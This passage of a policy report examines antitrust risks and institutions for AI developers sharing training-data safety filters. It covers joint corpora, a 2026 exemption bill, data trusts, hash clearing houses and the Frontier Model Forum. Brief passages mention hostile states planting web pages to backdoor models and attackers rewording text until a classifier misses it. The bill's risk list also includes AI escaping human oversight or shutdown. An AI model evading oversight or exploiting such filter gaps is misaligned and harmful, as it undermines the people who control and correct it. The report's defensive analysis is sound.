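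Insurers can pool statistics as combined figures, but language models have to train on the text itself. A pool's manager could remove contributors' names, mix their records together and release them after a delay. This would satisfy the concern in *Asnef-Equifax* that lenders could be identified, though a member might still recognize a competitor's data from its subject or style.

### Publishing an open corpus

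Publishing a corpus such as FineWeb for anyone to download carries little antitrust risk. A company that publishes alone has made no agreement with a rival. If several companies build a corpus together, a US court would probably apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would struggle to show harm from a product that competitors can use for free. The EU guidelines also treat information as low-risk when all competitors and customers can get it equally easily.

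Building and releasing an open corpus could still raise antitrust problems. Engineers who meet to choose web pages might also discuss when their next models will come out. The corpus's publishers could license it on terms that forbid users from competing with them, or release a poor version while keeping a better one for themselves. For most open corpora, however, copyright is a much greater legal risk than antitrust.

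### A closed pool among leading laboratories

Suppose five leading laboratories pool their users' conversations, licensed archives and expert-written tasks, and admit nobody else. The risk of coordination depends on how much the data reveals about each company's plans. Ten-year-old web pages reveal almost nothing, but a batch of new chemistry tasks may suggest which skills a company's next model will have, as orders to Scale AI did.

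The exclusion risk is probably greater. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called conduct that cuts companies off from key AI inputs a legitimate subject for antitrust inquiry, according to a Reuters report by Godoy. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson considers competition between model developers healthy and worries more about control of inputs such as chips and power (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). Neither was discussing data pools, but a pool would put the model developers themselves in control of an input.

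Under the rule of reason, an excluded startup would still need evidence that losing access to the pool harmed competition and not just the startup. The laboratories could point to FineWeb, independent vendors and the small teams that have built good models from public data. They could also argue that the startup lacked computing power, not text. The startup's argument would be stronger for expert-written tasks, which have few public substitutes.

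In Europe the laboratories would be asked more directly why they had refused the startup. They could not easily use the EU's exemption for joint research, because it covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. They would probably have to publish admission rules like Insurance Ireland's. Requiring every member to contribute as much data as the founders might look fair but exclude almost every newcomer, so charging a fee would be safer.

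Charging a fee also helps reduce free-riding, and antitrust law generally allows reasonable conditions of this kind. It would be less likely to allow the equal-gain arrangement that Colin-Mourre and colleagues designed. That arrangement keeps relative market shares unchanged, so a judge could see it as an agreement to divide the market.

### A common list of material to exclude

Developers could share a list of dangerous web pages and let each developer decide what to remove. This exchanges little commercial information and leaves every developer free to compete, so the antitrust risk should be fairly low under both systems. The risk is higher if they all promise to exclude the listed pages, because that limits what their models can do.

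Developers could also use a shared list to harm competitors. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a national safety code would approve plastic conduit, so they recruited people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal. The Supreme Court rejected the steel companies' claim to immunity from antitrust law. Similarly, a developer with an expensive medical archive could persuade the others to list free medical websites as dangerous, and competitors without an archive would lose their best source of medical text.

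The developers could reduce this risk by following the EU guidelines on technical standards. An agreement on a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can access the standard on fair terms. The developers could not safely publish the list itself, so they would have to publish its categories instead and let independent reviewers hear complaints from website owners.

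Antitrust exposure also depends on why developers list a page. If they used a shared list to refuse to train on articles from any publisher that had sued one of them, they would be boycotting those publishers, even if they called the articles unsafe.

### Joint bargaining with publishers

Agreeing on what to pay for data carries the most antitrust risk of the four arrangements. Suppose five developers would each have paid a publisher $10 million for its archive, but they agree to offer only $4 million. The publisher could reject a low offer from one developer and still sell to the other four, but if it rejects the joint offer, it loses all five sales. If it accepts, it receives $20 million instead of $50 million. Under US law it could sue for three times the $30 million difference, or $90 million, and each developer could be liable for the full amount. US courts treat such buyers' cartels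 as illegal *per se*. The EU likewise treats them as restrictions by object, which means that harmful effects need not be proved.

In real joint purchasing, by contrast, the developers might buy one license for a shared archive, let startups join, and remain free to negotiate alone. This would save the publisher from making dozens of separate contracts. A US court would probably apply the rule of reason. Under the EU guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause harm if the buyers together have no more than 15% of the market where they buy and no more than 15% of the market where they sell. Leading laboratories might well exceed that limit.

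Publishers who bargain together face the same rules. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a single license covering many composers' songs, partly because it offered something no composer could sell alone. Composers could still license their own work. A similar collective license for text might be lawful, but an agreement among newspapers to refuse separate deals would be much riskier. Members of Congress have proposed an antitrust exemption for news publishers that bargain jointly with technology platforms, but Congress has not passed one.

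### What the 2026 bill would exempt

In July 2026 two senators and two House members, one Republican and one Democrat from each chamber, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* to give AI companies more legal certainty. The bill would exempt exchanges of information or assistance about certain AI risks, as well as agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks.

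The bill lists six covered risks:

- theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system;
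- AI that improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. The bill defines "exclusive purpose" to mean that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the conduct serves other purposes. Companies that receive information would also need internal controls to limit its use for anything else.

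The word "assistance" explicitly includes data and software, so a training-data filter could qualify. Whether it did would depend on what it removed and why:

| What developers share | Likely to qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A list of pages about making biological weapons and software to find them | Yes | The list addresses a covered risk |
| The same list combined with a filter for spam and poor writing | Doubtful | Better writing is a commercial purpose |
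| Addresses of pages that a hostile state planted to create a backdoor | Yes | The bill's definition of unauthorized access includes manipulated data and compromised training datasets |
| Addresses of pages planted to promote one company's products | No | Advertising is not a covered risk |
| Digital fingerprints of child abuse images | No | The six risks do not include this material |
| General text for pretraining | No | The purpose is to build a better or cheaper model |
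| A promise to train only on filtered text | Perhaps, after notice | The promise limits training, so the rules for joint limits apply |

Ordinary antitrust rules would apply to conduct outside the exemption, which is not automatically illegal. Under those rules, sharing a list of child abuse images, for example, would carry little risk.

The second row conflicts with the precaution of combining safety and quality filters to hide which pages were dangerous. Under the bill, publishers who combine the filters could lose the exemption unless they show that the quality filter served mainly to protect the list of dangerous pages. Companies might find it easier to share that list privately and let each developer add its own quality filter.

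The bill requires companies to notify the Justice Department only of agreements to delay or limit AI. They would have to describe the risk and the proposed restriction in writing beforehand, but they would not need approval or have to wait for a reply. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so a competitor might never learn of the agreement. The sponsors' summary makes the requirement sound stricter, stating that companies must notify the department before "any coordinated action" (*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, Senator Adam Schiff's office). Under the bill's text, companies could exchange a filter without notifying anyone.

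The safeguards against abuse also differ between information sharing and joint delays. The bill states that the exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolization or boycotts, but this sentence does not mention the exemption for joint delays. Companies that agreed on a delay would still have to prove their exclusive purpose, and a disguised boycott should fail that test. If they did prove it, the Attorney General could obtain an injunction only by showing that the agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall, not just that it harmed competition.

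A US exemption would not change European law. Laboratories that sell in both places would still have to satisfy Article 101.

### Whether legal doubt prevents cooperation

Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane make the supporters' case in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August 2026. They argue that company lawyers cannot tell engineers which conversations with competitors are legally safe, so the lawyers forbid useful ones. Their main example is distillation. The head of an industry safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

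Schnabel and Crane also cite a precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to share information about cyberattacks because of antitrust advice. The agencies said that legitimate sharing was not a problem, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. Schnabel and Crane concede that the exemption may have changed little about what was legal, but say it made the law far clearer. Lawfare also published an argument that the mere possibility of enforcement can discourage companies from working together on safety.

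The evidence that fear of antitrust law is a major obstacle to sharing comes mostly from companies and their advocates, who would benefit from an exemption. Schnabel and Crane, whose institute advised the bill's sponsors, cite no case in which an enforcer challenged AI companies for sharing safety information, although there would be no such cases if companies were too afraid to share. They also acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. If legal doubt is the main obstacle, sharing should increase soon after the agencies issue clear guidance. If it doesn't, the companies probably had other reasons for keeping their information private.

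Their argument is also weaker for data pools than for urgent threats. They point out that research ventures usually need a formal contract to register, and that an agency opinion can take months. Both are serious problems when engineers discover an attack that could spread within days. But a corpus takes months to build anyway, and its members would want a contract, so the existing procedures suit it fairly well. A developer can also publish a filter on its own, as O'Brien and colleagues did, without needing an exemption.

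The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who coordinate or slow the release of AI need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of writing anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and objected to letting agencies trade competition for safety at all, since they might then do the same for other social goals. The Chamber does not name the respondents or report how many there were, so the panel is better evidence of the range of arguments than of what most experts think.

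Supporters and opponents largely agree about the law. Just Security's contributors also believe that public safety is a poor defense under the rule of reason, so they think Congress has to act. Opponents consider this rule a protection worth keeping, because companies can describe almost any restraint as safe.

### Sharing safety data and agreeing to slow down

Much of the opposition concerns a different kind of cooperation. In June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause in AI development that Anthropic had suggested. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

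Sharing a list of dangerous pages gives each competitor something it lacked, while an agreement to slow down restricts what competitors produce. Enforcers have objected to joint restraints on technology even when the companies were supposedly cooperating on a public problem. In 1969 the US government accused carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

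AI laboratories would have the opposite aim, because they would be holding back a product that might be dangerous. But a court or agency would see the same kind of agreement, and critics suspect that the companies would profit from a slower race whether or not it made anyone safer. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration has called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Ferguson has questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

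Officials seem less settled about other forms of cooperation. Ferguson criticized the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines for leaving businesses "in the dark", so an official can oppose an exemption and still support guidance. A senior US official has said enforcers need to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

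A shared filter can involve both kinds of cooperation. Giving it to a competitor is sharing safety data, while agreeing that nobody will train without it limits development, though far less than a pause would. Because the bill treats sharing and joint limits in separate clauses, Congress could pass the sharing clause alone. That would protect most of the cooperation a shared filter needs and avoid the strongest objection, but it would not help companies that want to bind one another to use the filter.

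### Where the bill stands

The bill has a broad range of endorsers, including Google, several AI safety groups and the America First Policy Institute, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*). The House version, H.R. 9914, went to the House Judiciary Committee (U.S. House, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Neither version had advanced by late August.

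Two influential Republican senators then opposed exemptions at a Judiciary Committee hearing on September 15. Ted Cruz described AI executives' requests as "lunacy", and Josh Hawley said he would never agree to let three or four of the world's most powerful companies "collude together". *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reposts the Politico report of their remarks.

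Supporters have also tried to use the annual defense bill. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. Congress was still working on the bill in mid-October, when the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

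## Institutional trials: data trusts, public data schemes and industry clearing houses

Even a clear antitrust exemption would not settle who should run a shared safety filter. The operator would have to handle dangerous material, keep competitors' secrets and answer to website owners whose pages the filter removes by mistake. Data trusts, public data schemes and industry clearing houses already manage data for many users, though mostly for other purposes.

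### Data trusts

A trustee looks after property for someone else. Global Solutions Initiative's *Reclaiming data trusts* explains that a data trust applies this arrangement to data, or to people's rights over data. The trustee has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the beneficiaries' interests ahead of its own.

In 2017 a report for the UK government recommended data trusts as a way for organizations to share data with AI developers, as Lau, Penner and Wong (2019) recount. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposed a version meant to serve the people the data describes. Few people have the time or knowledge to bargain with every company that collects data about them. Under the proposal, people would pool their existing rights under European privacy law, and a trustee with "undivided loyalty" would exercise those rights on their behalf.

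Suppose 50,000 patients join a trust whose terms allow cancer research but forbid advertising. A developer who wants their records negotiates once with the trustee instead of asking each patient. The trustee can set conditions or refuse. Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different aims, so that a patient who finds one too permissive can switch to another.

Lawyers disagreed about whether this was possible. In 2019 the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, published a legal report that cast doubt on whether trust law suited data, partly because data is not ordinary property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that the trust would hold people's legal rights over the data, so it doesn't matter whether the data itself is property.

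The Open Data Institute (ODI) ran three data trust pilots in early 2019 with government funding. The first covered pooling images and sound recordings to help catch wildlife traffickers, the second covered food companies' waste figures, and the third covered electric car parking and public housing heating in the London borough of Greenwich. These were feasibility studies lasting a few months, and none had produced a working trust by the end. The ODI found demand for an independent steward, but concluded that a contract or an ordinary company could often do the job, and that a steward needs a clear purpose and lasting funding.

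The general idea of a data trust survived better than the legal form. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who ran or studied such projects. Existing projects performed many of a data trust's functions but still had difficulty performing all of them. The projects the paper examined in detail included Driver's Seat, a cooperative through which ride-share drivers pool data about their work. In 2022 an initiative that Delacroix and Lawrence helped lead funded three more pilots, including one for a town in Devon and one for a study of Scottish births.

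There appears to be no public record of a data trust supplying a major AI developer. One likely reason is that developers can download trillions of tokens of web text without negotiating with anyone. Trusts have more to offer when the data is private, such as medical records or conversations with chatbots.

A trustee can refuse developers access only to the data in the trust, which limits how useful this power is for safety. If the trustee withheld a paper on making a virus more infectious, developers could still find it on the web. The trustee also owes loyalty to the contributors, and most of the people a biological weapon might kill are not contributors. A charitable trust with public safety among its stated purposes would avoid this second problem, but developers could still get withheld data elsewhere.

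### Public and nonprofit data schemes

Governments and universities have tried to make more data available without relying on trust law. These schemes have produced very different amounts of usable data.

| Scheme | Who contributes | Who may train on the data | What it has delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-altruism organizations | People and companies who volunteer data | Users whose purpose fits what the contributors agreed to | A handful of registered organizations and no known corpus for a major language model |
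| European data spaces | Companies, hospitals and public bodies, by sector | It varies; health data requires a permit | Rules and technical platforms, with most reuse of health data due to begin in March 2029 |
| Britain's National Data Library | Public bodies | Not settled for most datasets | Funding of over £100 million and early test projects |
| Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative | Libraries | Anyone who accepts its terms, which limited the first release to noncommercial use | Nearly a million books, released in June 2025 |

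The data-altruism rules come from the EU's Data Governance Act, which took effect in September 2023. A registered organization must be a nonprofit, keep a record of everyone who uses the data and report on its work each year. Such a record would have helped LAION in 2023, when it didn't know who had copies of its data and could only ask publicly for them to be deleted. But few organizations registered, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules.

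The European Health Data Space is stricter. A developer with a permit will work on patients' records inside a secure computing environment and take out only anonymous results. Keeping the records there makes them much easier to correct or withdraw than records in a downloaded corpus. This arrangement may not suit large language models, however, because a model can memorize parts of its training data and so might not count as an anonymous result.

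Britain's National Data Library is meant to make public-sector data easier to find and use. In January 2026, the government announced test projects involving weather data from the Met Office and legal documents from the National Archives. These datasets could help developers of specialized tools but would not replace a general web corpus.

Harvard's project has delivered the most text for language models. It began in December 2024 with money from OpenAI and Microsoft. Its first collection contains 242 billion tokens from out-of-copyright books that Google scanned in Harvard's libraries, equal to about 4% of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3. Most of the books are at least about a century old. They contain racist passages and discredited medicine but hardly anything about modern virology, so curating them would teach a developer little about removing weapons knowledge. The project has offered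 users guidance on harmful passages, which leaves each developer to decide what to remove.

A public body could in principle filter far more data than its own. It could hire biologists with security clearances and would have no product to favor, but its filter would carry a greater risk of political censorship than one run by a nonprofit.

### How clearing houses match known files

Internet companies already share one kind of safety filter on a large scale. They compare uploads with lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of images and videos that someone has already identified as child abuse or terrorist material. It works as follows:

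1. A trained analyst at a child-protection group confirms that an image is illegal.
2. Software computes its hash, and the group adds the hash to a list. Nobody can reconstruct a viewable picture from the hash alone in normal use, so companies can hold the list without holding illegal images.
3. A company computes the hash of every image that its users upload.
4. If an upload's hash is close enough to one on the list, the company blocks the image or sends it to a reviewer.
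5. In the United States, the company must report apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

How closely two images must resemble each other to match depends on the type of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it catches only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or slightly recolors the picture. PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, turns an image into 256 bits. Two unrelated images differ in about 128 bits on average, and Facebook recommended treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. If the bits were independent coin flips, the number of differing bits would have a standard deviation of 8, so a chance match would be about 12 standard deviations below the average. Real images have more in common than coin flips do, but false matches are still rare.

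The system reaches much of the internet. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, many of which began with a hash match. For terrorist material, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. It now has about 30 member companies and holds hashes of several hundred thousand images and videos.

AI developers already use this system for training data. In April 2024 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several smaller companies promised the child-protection group Thorn that they would, among other things, remove child abuse material from their training data. Each company can check its own files against the same lists, so none has to show its data to the others. This is the clearest existing case of many laboratories applying one body's safety judgments, although the companies publish little about how thoroughly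 they check their data.

### Errors and accountability

A mistaken entry on a shared list can lead companies to remove the same harmless file repeatedly. Meta's own list once included a cartoon criticizing police violence in Colombia. Its Oversight Board reported in 2022 that 215 people had appealed the resulting removals and 98% of them had won, but Meta left the cartoon on the list until the board took up the case. On a list that many companies use, the same mistake would spread further, and a successful appeal to one company might not lead the others to correct it.

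Child-protection groups have fairly good checks against this. Their analysts examine images before listing them, and an outside audit of NCMEC's list, published in 2024, found that 99.99% of the entries it checked were correct. The audit shows that independent auditors can inspect even material that most people can't legally possess.

GIFCT has a harder task because context matters more. The same video of an execution can be propaganda on one page and evidence of a war crime on another, so GIFCT lets each member decide what to do about a match. Outsiders cannot inspect the files behind its hashes, so they can't tell how often it lists journalism or legitimate political speech. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that such cooperation gives a few companies joint control over speech without making them answerable for it. A shared list of "dangerous"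 training text would be open to the same objection, especially if its operators kept it secret, even for good reasons.

### Why fingerprints work badly for dangerous knowledge

Fingerprints can identify a known file, but dangerous instructions remain dangerous when someone rewords them. Even videos are hard to fingerprint when people keep altering them. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, but the other 300,000 got through. It eventually shared fingerprints for more than 800 visibly different versions.

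Text is easier to alter, and paraphrasing makes a copy much harder to detect. Under the formula FineWeb uses to find duplicate pages, a copy that shares 90% of its five-word sequences with the original has a 99.96% chance of being matched. If someone rewrites the page and only 10% of the sequences remain, the chance falls to about 1 in 7 million. A fingerprint list would catch the gardening portal's copy of the page on pruning apple trees, but not a neighbor's explanation of the same method in different words.

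Secrecy is another difficulty. A public list of text fingerprints would reveal which pages are dangerous, much as a published filtered corpus would, because anyone could fingerprint Common Crawl's pages and look for matches. A clearing house could keep the list private and ask developers to send fingerprints of their pages, but then it would learn a great deal about each developer's corpus.

Fingerprints are still useful for material that spreads as exact or nearly exact copies, such as abuse images, a leaked laboratory manual or pages an attacker planted to create a backdoor. For everything else, a shared filter needs a classifier that can recognize dangerous content in unfamiliar wording.

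### What the leading laboratories share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed an agreement to share safety information. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Members may use the shared information only for safety and security.

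Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, according to its report *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The group has also used the agreement to develop test datasets for questions about biology and hacking that have both harmless and harmful uses. It calls the first year's results promising, but gives no figures that an outsider could use to check this.

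The agreement covers training data only in limited ways. The Forum's descriptions don't mention a common corpus or a shared filter for pretraining data. The agreement does list data poisoning as an example of a weakness, so a member that found planted pages in Common Crawl could warn the others. Members may also use shared information to generate synthetic examples for fine-tuning, if the purpose is to fix a known safety gap. This fine-tuning could make the models more alike in their weaknesses. If all six companies trained their models to resist the same collection of jailbreaks, the models might still be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks outside it.

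The Forum's membership is also limited, and Just Security notes that it excludes SpaceXAI and all startups. A filter shared only within the Forum would therefore not reach the small developers who use published corpora unmodified. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. It also hopes to host safety tools that are too sensitive to publish, and a classifier for dangerous text would fit that description.

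In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver. His view may be compatible with the Forum director's testimony about antitrust fears, because talks about testing standards are less revealing and less restrictive than joint action against customers suspected of distillation.

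The three companies' main project is a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would be modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. None of the planned functions journalists have described concerns training data. The authority could later ask the auditors it certifies to inspect a company's data filters, but its members would have to decide on that separately.

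Outsiders already distrust the plan. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry fear the standards will become a barrier to entry. The chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with those laboratories, but its question about who writes the rules would apply equally to a shared filter.

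### What to share and how to audit it

Laboratories could cooperate on safety curation without pooling their corpora. The alternatives reveal much less to competitors:

| What laboratories share | What competitors learn | Who could audit it |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus | The sources, the owner's idea of quality and any licensed text | Anyone if it is public, otherwise members or an appointed inspector |
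| A classifier | Little about the owner's data | Researchers with access to the classifier and to labeled test documents |
| Labels, meaning experts' judgments of sample documents | What the owner considers dangerous, and a little about its sources | Other experts, who can judge the same documents independently |
| An exclusion list | Which pages the owner found and rejected | Reviewers who can read the pages, helped by complaints from site owners |
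| Test results | How capable a model is and where it is weak, perhaps before release | Testers who can run the same questions on the same model |

Some shared safety resources also help attackers. A classifier that finds dangerous pages for removal can find the same pages for someone who wants to read them, and an attacker with a copy can keep rewriting a page until the classifier no longer flags it. Labels and exclusion lists point directly to the dangerous material. Test results are safer to share if the questions stay secret, but they don't clean any data by themselves.

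Labels look like the best starting point because they are expensive to produce, reveal little of commercial value, and can be used by each laboratory to train its own classifier. Training separate classifiers would keep some of the benefit of using different filters, although any gaps in the labels would affect them all.

Auditing what a filter removes takes much less work than auditing what it misses. In the earlier example of a two-stage filter on a shared corpus, a reviewer who read 100 random removals would find about 90 harmless pages and see the problem in a day or two. Only about 1 in 8,400 of the remaining documents is one the filter should have caught, so finding 30 of them at random would mean reading around 250,000 pages. Auditors would do better to hide known dangerous documents in the corpus and count how many the filter catches. The hidden documents need to be realistic, because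 unrealistic ones misled Anthropic's researchers when they compared classifiers.

The child-protection groups are the closest existing model for a shared filter. Trained people make the judgments, outsiders have audited them, and competing AI developers can use the results without pooling data. A filter for dangerous biology would require scientists instead of image analysts, and they would disagree more often about what to remove. The UK's AI Security Institute could plausibly do this work, since its staff helped build the filter described in *Deep Ignorance*.

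Several bodies could divide the work. A government institute could maintain the labels and train a classifier, and publishers such as Hugging Face could run it on the corpora that small developers use. The Frontier Model Forum could distribute the classifier to large companies to run on their private data. No such arrangement appears to exist yet. Dividing the work would limit a government's power over what models learn, because a publisher that considered one of the institute's categories political could leave that category out.
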